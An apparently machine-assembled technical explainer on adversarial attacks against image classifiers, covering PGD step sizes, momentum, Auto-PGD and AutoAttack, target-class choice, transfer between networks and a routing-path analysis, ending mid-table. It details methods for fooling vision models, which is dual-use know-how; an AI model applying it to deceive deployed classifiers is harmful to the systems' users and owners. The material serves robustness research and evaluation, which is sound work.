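The allowed intervals of all the pixel values form a box around the original image, and each limit is a face of that box. If α is at least 2ε, any step towards a limit reaches it, wherever the value was before. Suppose ε = 8, α = 16, and the loss is lowest when one pixel value is 2 above its original. The first step takes the value to 8 above its original, the second to 8 below, and the third to 8 above again. The value keeps jumping between opposite faces and never gets near the point of lowest loss, which two steps of size 1 would reach.

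If α is too small for the number of steps, the attack can't reach the limit ε. Ten steps of 0.1 change a pixel value by at most 1, even if ε is 8. The network may then look robust because the attack hardly changed the image. Changes below 0.5 also disappear when software rounds the pixel values to save the file.

Yang and colleagues measured how much of the budget PGD uses. With ε = 8/255, they attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on attacked images to make a network resistant. The share of pixel values at their limits was 31.7% after one step, 74.5% after three and 86.9% after seven. The network's accuracy was 65.5% after one step, 46.7% after three and 43.2% after seven, so the last four steps added little.

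Having more pixel values at the limit does not always make an attack stronger. Yang and colleagues' Raw Gradient Descent, which drops the sign function, left only 70.6% of the values at the limit but reduced accuracy slightly further, to 42.9%. It keeps a running perturbation that it never clips, and clips only a copy to compute the gradient and produce the final image. The running perturbation therefore preserves how far past the limit earlier gradients pushed each value, which ordinary clipping erases.

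Choosing a good fixed step size takes some trial and error. Yang and colleagues tried seven step sizes for PGD, from 0.2ε to 2ε. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, describe iterative sign attacks with a single start as highly sensitive to the step size, and draw it at random instead of fixing it.

### Random starts

PGD differs from the iterative sign attack only in its random start. Mądry and colleagues add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value before the first step. The attacker can also run PGD several times from different random points and keep any image that succeeds.

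A random start increases the distance a pixel value may have to move, because a value that begins at −ε is 2ε from the opposite limit. With seven steps of 2 and a budget of 8, such a value gets no further than +6. In tests with varying budgets, Mądry and colleagues therefore took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, enough to reach the edge of the box from any starting point and still move along it.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at widely separated images but with very similar losses, which suggests that one start usually does about as well as another. Restarts still lowered the accuracy of the paper's adversarially trained MNIST network, from 93.2% under 40 steps from one start to 90.4% under 40 steps from each of 20 starts. Increasing the steps from 40 to 100 with one start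 lowered it only to 91.8%, but took an eighth as many steps in total as the 20 starts.

Starting from the original image helps when studying how one network responds to one image, because the attack gives the same result each time and no random noise enters the comparison between the original and the altered image.

### Momentum

In their momentum attack, Dong and colleagues take the sign of a running sum of all the gradients so far. For a targeted attack with target class t, the update is

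gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇ₓJ(xₖ, t) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₖ, t)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = Clip{xₖ − α sign(gₖ₊₁)}.

The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier sum remains. Dividing each gradient by ‖·‖₁, the sum of its entries' absolute values, gives every gradient the same total size. Dong and colleagues include this division because gradient size varies from one step to the next. Setting μ = 0 gives the plain iterative attack, and with μ = 1 every earlier gradient keeps its full weight.

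Suppose the scaled slopes for one pixel value are −3, −2 and +1 in three successive steps. The plain attack raises the value twice and then lowers it. With μ = 1 the sums are −3, −5 and −4, so the momentum attack raises it all three times.

In Dong and colleagues' untargeted test, the attack on Inception v3 succeeded on every image, with or without momentum. When the same images were given to Inception v4, it misclassified 22.8% of those made without momentum and 48.8% of those made with it. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to steadier update directions, which help the attack escape from regions peculiar to one network. They also say the cause may be simpler, because a pixel value that keeps moving in one direction ends up further from its original, which gives the perturbation a larger Euclidean size.

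### Automatic step sizes and current practice

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) names the fixed step size as one reason why PGD can make a network look more robust than it is. In the paper's alternative, Auto-PGD, the user chooses only the number of steps.

Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, which would be too large for the whole attack but lets it explore the box quickly. At fixed checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step is halved in either of two cases:

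- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The latter condition detects when an attack is cycling. After each halving of the step size, Auto-PGD returns to the best image found so far. With ε = 8, the step size can go from 16 to 8, 4, 2, 1 and below. The method also uses a form of momentum, adding a quarter of the previous movement to three quarters of the new one.

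Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. It reduced average accuracy to 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the most successful fixed-step version, which used momentum and a step of ε/4. A well-chosen fixed step is therefore nearly as good, at least on average, but the user has to find it. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with one based on ratios of logit differences had a larger effect, lowering average accuracy under Auto-PGD to 48.5%.

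Auto-PGD is part of AutoAttack, which is the de facto standard for measuring robustness according to *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and once for each of nine target classes, with 100 steps per run, and adds two attacks of other kinds. It uses the targeted runs to find any wrong label, so its result is not a targeted success rate. Fixed step sizes are also still used. For example, the 2026 study of a CLIP-based detector used the same budget and step size as the Torchattacks defaults for the momentum attack.

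### Small gradients near the target class

The gradient of the target-class loss shrinks as the attack succeeds. If p_t is the probability of the target class, the gradient is

∇ₓJ(x, t) = (1 − p_t) × (Σ wᵢ∇zᵢ − ∇z_t),

where the sum runs over the other classes and wᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − p_t) is each one's share of the remaining probability. At the start p_t is usually close to 0, and the factor in front is close to 1. When p_t reaches 0.99, the factor is 0.01. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, give an example with two classes: if the target's logit is 20 higher than the other, the remaining probability is only about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

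An untargeted attack has this problem at the start, but a targeted attack has it at the end, usually after the label has changed.

The sign step keeps its full size however small the gradient is, so the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy mostly doesn't affect it. This casts doubt on a common explanation, given by Zhao and colleagues, that targeted images transfer poorly because this gradient vanishes. They propose minimising −z_t instead, because its slope with respect to the target logit is always −1. Images made with that loss do transfer better, but in exact arithmetic the sign step removes differences in size between the two gradients. The improvement more likely comes from a change of direction, because −z_t only raises the target logit, while cross-entropy also lowers the logits of the strongest competitors.

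Weng and colleagues' observations are compatible with this reading. They tracked the logits of 50 attacked images on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target's lead over the other classes soon stopped growing, and the logits then fell together. With Zhao and colleagues' loss, the target logit and its lead kept rising, as did the logits of other classes. Weng and colleagues' own remedy is to divide all logits by a constant, such as 5 or 20, before the softmax. This keeps the gradient larger, but it also spreads the weights wᵢ over more classes and so changes the gradient's direction.

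The size of the gradient does matter when it is too small for the computer to represent. Yu and colleagues put the relative precision of 32-bit numbers at 2⁻²³, or about 10⁻⁷, and that of 16-bit numbers at 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. With two classes, the other class's probability falls below these levels when the target logit leads by about 16 for 32-bit numbers and about 7 for 16-bit numbers. Rounding can then make p_t exactly 1 and the slope for the target logit 0. Entries of the input gradient that are too small to represent also become 0, and since the sign of 0 is 0, those pixel values stop changing.

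Croce and Hein found that nearly all entries of the gradient were zero on one CIFAR-10 network, which made untargeted PGD ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the network's labels, restored the gradient and gave a much lower estimate of its robustness. Yu and colleagues instead rescale the logits at every step according to the gap between the two highest. In a targeted attack, zeros that appear in the gradient after the label has changed do not reduce success on the attacked network, but they stop the attack from strengthening the target class further.

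Momentum is the other exception, because it adds gradients together before taking the sign. Dong and colleagues' division keeps large early gradients from outweighing small late ones by making them all count equally, but after 20 steps with μ = 1 the latest gradient is still only one of 20 terms. Li and colleagues found that successive perturbations in a targeted momentum attack became almost parallel in the last steps, which they call "noise curing", although they averaged over only ten images. They argue that the attack can then no longer adjust its direction near the target, so they use a loss whose gradient grows as the attack approaches it. Zhao and colleagues object that this makes the attack overshoot. In their tests with several networks of different designs, Li and colleagues' loss did worse than cross-entropy.

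### The printed-photo test

Many small steps can fit a perturbation closely to the exact pixel values the network receives. Kurakin and colleagues tested how well such perturbations survive being printed and photographed. They took the photographs with a phone and deliberately avoided careful control of the lighting, angle and distance. Software then cropped each picture from the photograph and returned it to its original shape.

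Their measure, the destruction rate, is the share of attacked images that the network classifies correctly again after someone prints and photographs them. It covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Each experiment used 102 images, either random or selected. In the selected sets, the network gave every attacked image a wrong label with a probability of at least 0.8.

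| Attack | Images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| One step (FGSM) | selected | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Iterative, untargeted | random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, untargeted | selected | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, least likely class | random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
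| Iterative, least likely class | selected | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

The one-step images survived printing and photographing best at every budget. For random images with ε = 16, the order of the attacks by strength reversed. The network's accuracy went from 36.3% before printing to 36.4% on the photographs for the one-step images, from 28.4% to 49.0% for the untargeted iterative ones, and from 1.0% to 60.0% for those aimed at the least likely class.

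When Kurakin and colleagues selected images that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence, the one-step attack survived printing and photography more often, but both iterative attacks survived less often. They had not expected this, and suggest that iterative attacks often reach high confidence through subtle adjustments that printing and photography destroy.

The test does not separate the effect of a perturbation's fineness from the effect of its size. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full ε, while the iterative attacks change some by less, so the larger size of the one-step perturbations may explain part of the difference. The destruction rate counts an image as surviving if it has any wrong label, so even fewer photographs may have kept the target label.

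Kurakin and colleagues also tested simple digital changes on 1,000 images with ε = 16. Changing brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the errors caused by FGSM and the untargeted iterative attack, and less than 20% of those caused by the targeted attack. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which disturb fine detail, undid up to 80% to 90% of the errors caused by the iterative attacks.

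## Choosing the target class: effects on difficulty and success

An attacker has to choose a target class as well as a step size, a number of steps and a perturbation budget. Each ImageNet image has 999 possible target classes, and some are much harder to reach than others. A targeted success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers explain how they picked the targets.

### Rules for choosing the target

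| Rule | Target class | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | The wrong class with the highest probability on the unmodified image | The network's likeliest mistake |
| Random | Any wrong class, with equal chances | Typical difficulty |
| Least likely | The class with the lowest probability on the unmodified image | A label the network considers almost impossible |
| Most similar in meaning | The class whose name is closest to the source class's | Confusion between related things |
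| Least similar in meaning | The class whose name is furthest from the source class's | An absurd label |
| Every class in turn | Each wrong class, with a separate attack for each | The easiest and hardest targets for the image |

In *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) criticize the least-likely rule, which Kurakin and colleagues used. The least likely class can depend on incidental features of an image, such as its background or a second object. Two networks may also rank the classes differently, so a comparison between them may use different targets for the same image.

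Targeting the least likely class also makes some pairs of original and target class more common than others. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, tried to guess an attacked image's original label from its new one, using a record of how earlier attacks had changed labels. The attacked networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, so a blind guess would be right about 0.3% of the time. On ResNet-50, the researchers guessed correctly for 0.3% of images attacked with random targets and 6.0% of images attacked with the least likely class as the target.

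Filus and Cruz-Duarte instead fix one target per source class in a lookup table, based only on the class names. One version scores the similarity of two classes from their positions in the WordNet tree. The others turn each name into a list of numbers with a language model (BERT or TinyLLAMA) or the text encoder of CLIP, an image-and-text model, and compare the lists. The WordNet score gives many distant classes the same value, so the choice of the "least similar" class can depend on the order in which the software sorts them.

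### The distance to a target in a linear classifier

A linear classifier shows what makes a target hard to reach. Let wᵢ be the list of weights for class i, so that its logit is zᵢ = wᵢ·x plus a constant. To overtake class k, the target t has to close the gap zₖ − z_t. A perturbation η reduces this gap by (w_t − wₖ)·η. By the same argument as for the one-step attack, the best choice under a per-pixel limit ε is η = ε sign(w_t − wₖ), which reduces the gap by ε‖w_t − wₖ‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is again the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm). The target draws level with class k when the change to each pixel value reaches

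εₖ = (zₖ − z_t) / ‖w_t − wₖ‖₁.

The target class must score higher than every other class, so the perturbation budget has to exceed the largest budget needed to outscore any one of them. Even that may not be enough, because the best perturbation for outscoring one class can differ from the best for another.

Applied to the four-pixel example, whose source class is "tabby cat", the formula gives these distances:

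| Target | Class to overtake | Logit gap | L1 distance between weights | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger cat | tabby cat | 0.6 | 2 | 0.30 |
| car wheel | tabby cat | 2.6 | 7 | 0.37 |
| car wheel | tiger cat | 2.0 | 5 | 0.40 |

The attack needs a change of just over 0.3 to reach "tiger cat" and just over 0.4 to reach "car wheel". In this case a single perturbation meets both conditions for "car wheel". Lowering the first two pixel values by 0.4 and raising the last two by 0.4 gives logits of 1.4 for "tabby cat" and 1.6 for each of the other two classes. "Car wheel" therefore overtakes "tiger cat" last, even though the attack started from a tabby.

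The logit gap between "car wheel" and the source class is more than four times the gap for "tiger cat", but the required change to the image is only a third larger. The two cat classes have similar weights, so most changes that lower one logit also lower the other. "Car wheel" depends on different pixels, so each unit of change moves its logit further relative to the cat logits.

The runner-up and least-likely rules rank targets by probability, which accounts for only the numerator of the distance formula, because the logit gap between two classes equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This is a weakness because a less probable class can be closer than a more probable one if its weights differ more from those of the source class.

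In a deep network, the gradients of the logits take the place of the weights, so the formula gives only a local estimate.

### Easiest, average and hardest targets in 2016

Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made an early systematic comparison of target classes. They defined the best case as the easiest wrong class to target, the average case as a random wrong class and the worst case as the hardest. Their own attack minimises the difference between the highest logit among the other classes and the target's logit, because the target's logit must exceed all the others.

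They used 1,000 images from each dataset. For the sign attacks, they searched for the smallest budget that produced the target label, using a step size of 1/256 in the iterative version. The table gives the maximum change on the 0-to-1 scale, averaged over successful attacks only, with the targeted success rate in brackets.

| Dataset and attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
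|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, iterative sign attack | 0.14 (100%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.26 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| CIFAR-10, iterative sign attack | 0.0078 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.023 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.0092 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |
| ImageNet, iterative sign attack | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
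| ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

The paper's ImageNet table labels the two extremes "untargeted" and "least likely", but its text describes them as the easiest and hardest of 100 randomly chosen targets. The attacks were run against Inception v3 on 1,000 images that it had classified correctly. Without that restriction, many of the easiest cases would have needed no change to the image.

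A single step was enough for the easiest ImageNet targets but reached a random target on only 2% of the images. Repeating the step raised the success rate to 99%. With the iterative sign attack, the hardest targets still required 7.5 times as much change as the easiest ones, compared with 2.5 times for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Some of the hard targets' apparent difficulty therefore came from the sign attack's failure to find the smallest perturbation. The ratios are rough because they depend on a change of 0.004, which is about 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

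### Targets close and distant in meaning

Filus and Cruz-Duarte tested their lookup tables with five attacks on three ImageNet networks: EfficientNetV2-B0, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2. Averaged over all attacks and networks, the targeted success rate was 46% to 56% for the most similar targets and 39% to 44% for the least similar, depending on the similarity measure. The paper's formula for this rate would count failures as printed, because it has an inequality sign instead of an equals sign. The results make sense only with the equals sign.

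These averages combine attacks of very different strength. The ranges below cover the three networks and the four measures of similarity.

| Attack | Most similar target | Least similar target |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Iterative sign attack with momentum | 87–100% | 80–100% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 10–47% | 1–24% |
| SPSA, which estimates the gradient from outputs | 7–38% | 0–9% |
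| FGSM | 4–27% | 0–4% |

The choice of target made no visible difference for PGD, the attack most similar to the plain iterative sign attack. With momentum, almost all the difference came from ResNet50V2, where success fell from 94% to 80% with CLIP's targets but was 95% with WordNet's. On the other two networks, success was at least 97% for every kind of target.

The lower overall average for distant targets thus comes mostly from the three weaker attacks. FGSM changed the label of 87% to 95% of the images, but rarely to the intended one. The low figures for Carlini and Wagner's attack are probably due to its settings, since it reached every target in their own tests.

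Choosing the class least similar in meaning to the correct one may also be a poor way to find the hardest target. Filus and Cruz-Duarte measured where the labels given after the attack fell in each network's own ranking of classes by similarity to the correct class, from 0 (the correct class) to 1 (the most distant). For attacks that almost always hit their target, the average should match the average position of the targets. The highest average for any set of targets chosen as least similar in meaning was 0.57, while random targets would average about 0.5. Classes whose names are far apart in a language model therefore seem to be only moderately far apart in the image classifier.

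### The extra change needed for a chosen target

Even when success rates are near 100%, some targets may need larger perturbations than others. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the required perturbations directly in June 2026. They also argued theoretically that the extra perturbation needed to reach a chosen target shrinks as the number of pixels increases.

Their theorem treats every possible image with n pixel values as a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. It rests on the concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces by which nearly all points lie close to any region that fills a fixed share of the volume. The theorem has two main assumptions:

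- The classifier assigns at least a share V₀ of the cube to every class, and V₀ does not shrink as n grows.
- The images of each source class are spread out, so that their probability density never exceeds some finite limit U.

The proof expands the target's region in two stages. Expanding it by slightly more than √(ln(1/V₀)/π) in every direction makes it fill at least half the cube. Expanding it by a further ε leaves out at most exp(−πε²) of the cube, and so at most U exp(−πε²) of the source class. All other images of that class lie within the combined distance of the target's original region.

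An untargeted attack needs only the second expansion, because the wrong classes together already fill more than half the cube. A targeted attack also needs the first, whose size does not depend on the number of pixels. For V₀ = 1/1000, the first expansion is a Euclidean distance of about 1.5, which is about the same as changing every value of a VGG-16 input by 1/255. If the average squared change per pixel value is held constant, ε grows with √n, so this fixed extra distance becomes a smaller fraction of ε as n grows.

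The paper's own data cast doubt on the second assumption. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed each class of three real datasets in a box and estimated its volume as exp(−λn). For a dataset of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. Volumes this small make U so large that the guaranteed probability falls below zero. The estimates relied on altered copies of the photographs, at least 30,000 per class, because there were too few originals.

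Small class volumes also weaken the case for the first assumption. The paper justifies it by arguing that an accurate classifier must give every class a substantial part of the cube. But if real images occupy almost none of the cube, a classifier can be accurate on them and still assign nearly all the remaining points, most of which look like noise, to a few classes.

The experiments do not depend on these assumptions. They used photographs of 15 kinds of seed (VegSeed), photographs of 30 kinds of food (Food-30) and synthetic pictures from 10 image generators (ResynthDB), each at four resolutions. The attack was a Euclidean version of PGD that took small steps until it succeeded, with no effective limit on the total change. For each setting, the paper gives the mean squared change at which 90% of the attacks succeed. The table shows the square root of the ratio of the targeted figure to the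 untargeted one, which is the ratio of the Euclidean distances.

| Dataset | Target | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | average | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| VegSeed | hardest | 2.50 | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| Food-30 | average | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Food-30 | hardest | 2.34 | 2.24 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| ResynthDB | average | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.97 |
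| ResynthDB | hardest | 2.54 | 1.85 | 1.93 | 2.55 |

A chosen target required 1.5 to 2 times the distance on average, and up to 2.5 times for the hardest class. The ratio fell with resolution for seeds and food. For the synthetic pictures it fell and then rose, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute to numerical fluctuations in very small perturbations. The comparison across resolutions is imperfect because they used the most robust network at each resolution, which was not always the same design.

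With only 10 to 30 classes, these datasets may understate how much more distance harder targets require on ImageNet. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on Inception v3, their Euclidean attack needed an average distance of 0.32 for the easiest target, 0.96 for a random one and 2.22 for the hardest. The random and hardest targets therefore needed about 3 and 7 times the distance of the easiest, although the images were 299 pixels wide. The networks and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but more classes would probably raise the ratio, since the target's score must exceed those of more classes and each class occupies a smaller share of the cube.

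These ratios use Euclidean distance and can differ if maximum change is used instead. In the four-pixel example, "car wheel" needs 1.6 times as much change as "tiger cat" by Euclidean distance, but 1.33 times as much by maximum change.

The two recent studies measured different things, so their findings are compatible. Filus and Cruz-Duarte found that the target had no effect on PGD's success, while Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that some targets need much larger perturbations than others. In the four-pixel example, an attack with a budget of 0.5 reaches both targets, but one with a budget of 0.35 reaches only "tiger cat". A test at 0.5 would find no difference in success, although the distances differ by a third. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found no pair of source and target classes for which the attack was impossible in practice. With enough steps and a large enough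 budget, an attack with full access to the network can produce almost any label, and the choice of target mainly affects how much the image has to change.

### Where untargeted attacks end up

Untargeted attacks tend to move an image into a class that the network already ranked highly. In tests on scene photographs, Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues compared the final label with the network's original ranking of the classes. On ResNet-50, untargeted FGSM changed the label to the runner-up class for 41.1% of the images and to one of the four most likely wrong classes for 73.9%. The shares were 65.8% and 92.1% for DeepFool, an attack that moves the image step by step towards the nearest estimated class boundary.

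The cross-entropy gradient explains much of this. An untargeted step lowers the true class's logit and raises the other classes' logits in proportion to their probabilities. In the four-pixel example, "tiger cat" starts with 88% of the probability not assigned to "tabby cat", so it gets 88% of the upward push, and this share grows as its probability rises.

The pattern weakens if the attack continues past the first wrong label. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues ran untargeted FGSM on another network, AlexNet, and could recover the original label from the wrong one for 15.8% of the images. When they required the wrong class to have a probability above 0.9, the share fell to 8.3%. They suggest that the usual wrong class often cannot reach such a high probability, so the attack ends in a different class.

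Aiming at a likely class can help even an attacker who would accept any wrong class. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, tested this with attacks that use only the network's output probabilities. Their method starts without a target and soon switches to whichever wrong class is most probable at that point. On 100 images with ResNet-50, it raised the success rate of one attack, SimBA, from 43% to 70%, and that of another, Square Attack with a cross-entropy loss, from 81% to 94%. Random targets reduced the rates to 14% and 53%. Targeting the second most probable class on the unmodified image worked almost as well as their method.

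The benefit of targeting a likely class disappeared when Square Attack used a loss that compares the true class with the highest-scoring other class at every step. It was also absent in an attack that estimates gradients, so an iterative sign attack that uses the exact gradient would probably benefit little. On two adversarially trained networks, targeting a likely class was not significantly different from using no target.

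### Attacking every class in turn

An untargeted attack can fail because it moves toward the runner-up when another class is nearer. Suppose an image has a single adjustable value, and its change δ must stay between −1 and 1. Class A trails the true class by 0.5 − 0.4δ, and class B trails it by 4 + 4.2δ. By the formula for linear classifiers, reaching A takes a change of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, which exceeds the limit. Reaching B takes a change of 4/4.2 ≈ 0.95 in the opposite direction, which is within the limit.

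An untargeted attack from the original image raises δ, because class A is far more probable than class B and contributes most of the gradient. The attack fails because A still trails the original class by 0.1 at δ = 1. An attack that targets B lowers δ to −1, where B leads by 0.2.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) built on this observation in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Their MultiTargeted attack runs PGD at least once for each wrong class t, maximising z_t − z_y, where y is the true class. For a linear classifier, each of these differences is a linear function of the image, so the attack can reach its maximum without getting stuck. An untargeted loss combines the differences into a function that can have several local maxima, and the starting point determines which one the attack reaches. Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds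 an error in a linear classifier if one exists within the budget.

They also compared the two approaches on a million random linear classifiers with three classes, giving each attack two starts. When an error was possible, untargeted PGD found one 96.2% of the time. When only one of the two wrong classes was within reach, untargeted PGD's success rate fell to 92.4%, while MultiTargeted still found every error. Good classifiers tend to have few wrong classes within reach, so this case matters most in practice.

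The proof does not extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues note that one can construct examples in which ordinary PGD does better. On the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 44.03% on CIFAR-10, the lowest figure on the public leaderboard at the time. On MNIST it reduced accuracy to 88.36%, but a carefully tuned untargeted PGD reduced it slightly further, to 88.21%.

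Running a separate attack for each of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes takes a lot of computation. Gowal and colleagues suggest attacking only the classes with the highest logits, although this can miss a class like B. AutoAttack similarly uses only nine targets per image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet.

For its targeted runs of Auto-PGD, AutoAttack maximises

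(z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2),

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. Multiplying all logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. The numerator compares the target only with the true class, so a third class may still come out on top, which would be a failure for an attacker who needs one particular label.

AutoAttack also includes a targeted version of FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and the query-based Square Attack. Croce and Hein combined different kinds of attack because a network can resist one kind and fail against another. They tested more than 50 networks from 35 papers, and in all but two cases AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original paper reported. For 13 networks the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

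### Transfer of the target label

An attack that reaches nearly any target on one network usually fails to produce the same label on another. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) attacked ResNet-50 using 1,000 ImageNet pictures, random targets and a budget of 16/255. They took 300 steps and used momentum and other additions meant to improve transfer. When the attack used the cross-entropy loss, eight other convolutional networks assigned the target label to between 4.6% and 40.5% of the images. ViT, which is a transformer rather than a convolutional network, assigned it to 0.8%, and CLIP assigned it to 0.1%.

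For VGG-16 the figure was 9.6%, compared with 36.5% for the plain untargeted attack in Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark. An untargeted image transfers if the second network scores any wrong class above the true one, whereas a targeted image has to make one particular class score above all 999 others. The classes that score close to the target may also be different in the second network.

Li and colleagues point out in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* that the usual loss rewards closeness to the target class but not distance from the source class. Some of their images therefore kept the original label on the second network. They added a term to the loss that pushes the image away from the source class.

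In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021), Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues argue that attacks on the output layer fit the exact class boundaries of one network, which are irrelevant to another. They tested attacks between networks with no classes in common, using a related class as a stand-in for the target. For example, an attacker whose network has a class for house cats but none for leopards could aim at "cat" to make the second network output "leopard". This worked for a variety of classes, and attacks on intermediate layers tended to transfer better than attacks on the output layer.

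Springer and colleagues attribute transfer to features that two networks share, where a feature is a pattern in the image that a unit in the network responds to. Their main evidence comes from making the images on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 instead of the standard one, while keeping the cross-entropy loss. Training against changes with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.1 raised success on the convolutional networks to between 32.1% and 78.8%. Training against changes of up to 1 raised success on ViT to 29.9% and on CLIP to 19.9%. Training against still larger changes reduced transfer, which they explain by the loss of features that ordinary networks use.

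Newer attacks transfer better, but the gap between network designs remains. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on ImageNet with "hen" as the target and a budget of 32/255, twice the usual. One of the strongest methods that used ResNet-50 produced the target label on 82.2% of images for ResNet-family networks, but on only 26.5% for ViT. Their own attack used CLIP instead and reached 77.2% for the ResNet family and 63.4% for ViT. It adds the same perturbation to every image, so its results do not apply directly to iterative sign attacks, which compute a new perturbation for each image.

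In the same study, Xu and colleagues tried five target classes on CIFAR-10, and average transfer success ranged from 90.1% for "dog" to 98.5% for "truck". The target class mattered more for some receiving networks than for others. Success ranged from 80.9% for "horse" to 97.5% for "truck" on VGG networks, but only from 96.1% to 98.9% on ViT.

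## The routing-path experiment: similarity to the target class by layer

A targeted success rate depends only on the network's output labels. In 2018, Wang and colleagues studied how a network arrives at a label by identifying the channels needed for its prediction on a single image. They call these channels, linked from layer to layer, the image's critical data routing path. In their examples, an attacked image's path diverged from the original image's path in the higher layers and came to resemble the paths of ordinary target-class images.

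### Fitting a routing path to one image

The method multiplies each channel's output by a number called a control gate. A gate of 0 turns the channel off, a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a larger gate amplifies it. Wang and colleagues rule out negative gates because these would reverse a channel's output and drastically change the network's behaviour. VGG-16 has 4,224 gates, one per convolutional channel. The method fits a separate set of gates for each image and doesn't change the network's weights.

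The gated network should give nearly the same output as the full network, with as many gates as possible at or near 0. Let pᵢ be the probability the full network gives class i, qᵢ the probability with the gates in place, and λⱼ the gate of channel j. The method minimises

−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ + γ Σⱼ λⱼ.

The first term is a cross-entropy that uses the full network's probabilities as the target instead of a single label. It is lowest when the gated network's probabilities match the full network's. The second term is an L1 penalty, which equals γ times the sum of the gates because no gate is negative. With γ = 0.05, a fully open gate adds 0.05 to the loss, so a gate stays open only if its channel lowers the first term enough to offset the penalty.

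All gates start at 1. Gradient descent then runs for 30 iterations, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9, and keeps every gate between 0 and 10. The method picks the iteration with the lowest loss among those in which the gated network gives the same label as the full network. The gates from that iteration, listed layer by layer, represent the routing path.

If a channel has no influence on the output, only the penalty acts on its gate, and with these settings the gate takes 29 of the 30 iterations to fall from 1 to 0. A gate that ends slightly above 0 may therefore belong to a channel with little influence on the output.

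Even so, the gates do identify channels that matter. On ImageNet's validation images, the paths contained 13.5% of VGG-16's channels on average, or about 570. Two simpler methods, which removed channels with small weights or small activations until the label changed, kept about 89%. When Wang and colleagues switched off the 1% of each path's channels with the largest gates, only five or six channels in the whole network, VGG-16's top-1 accuracy fell by about 34%.

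The fit never uses the true label. If the network labels a cat "car wheel", the gates preserve "car wheel".

### A three-channel example

Suppose a network has two classes and one layer with three channels. The first channel responds to fur and adds its activation to the "tabby cat" logit. The second responds to spokes and adds its activation to the "car wheel" logit. The third responds to the background and affects neither. The table gives the gates that minimise the loss when γ = 0.05.

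| Image | Activations (fur, spokes, background) | Label | Probability of label | Fitted gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cat | 4, 1, 2 | tabby cat | 0.953 | 0.69, 0, 0 |
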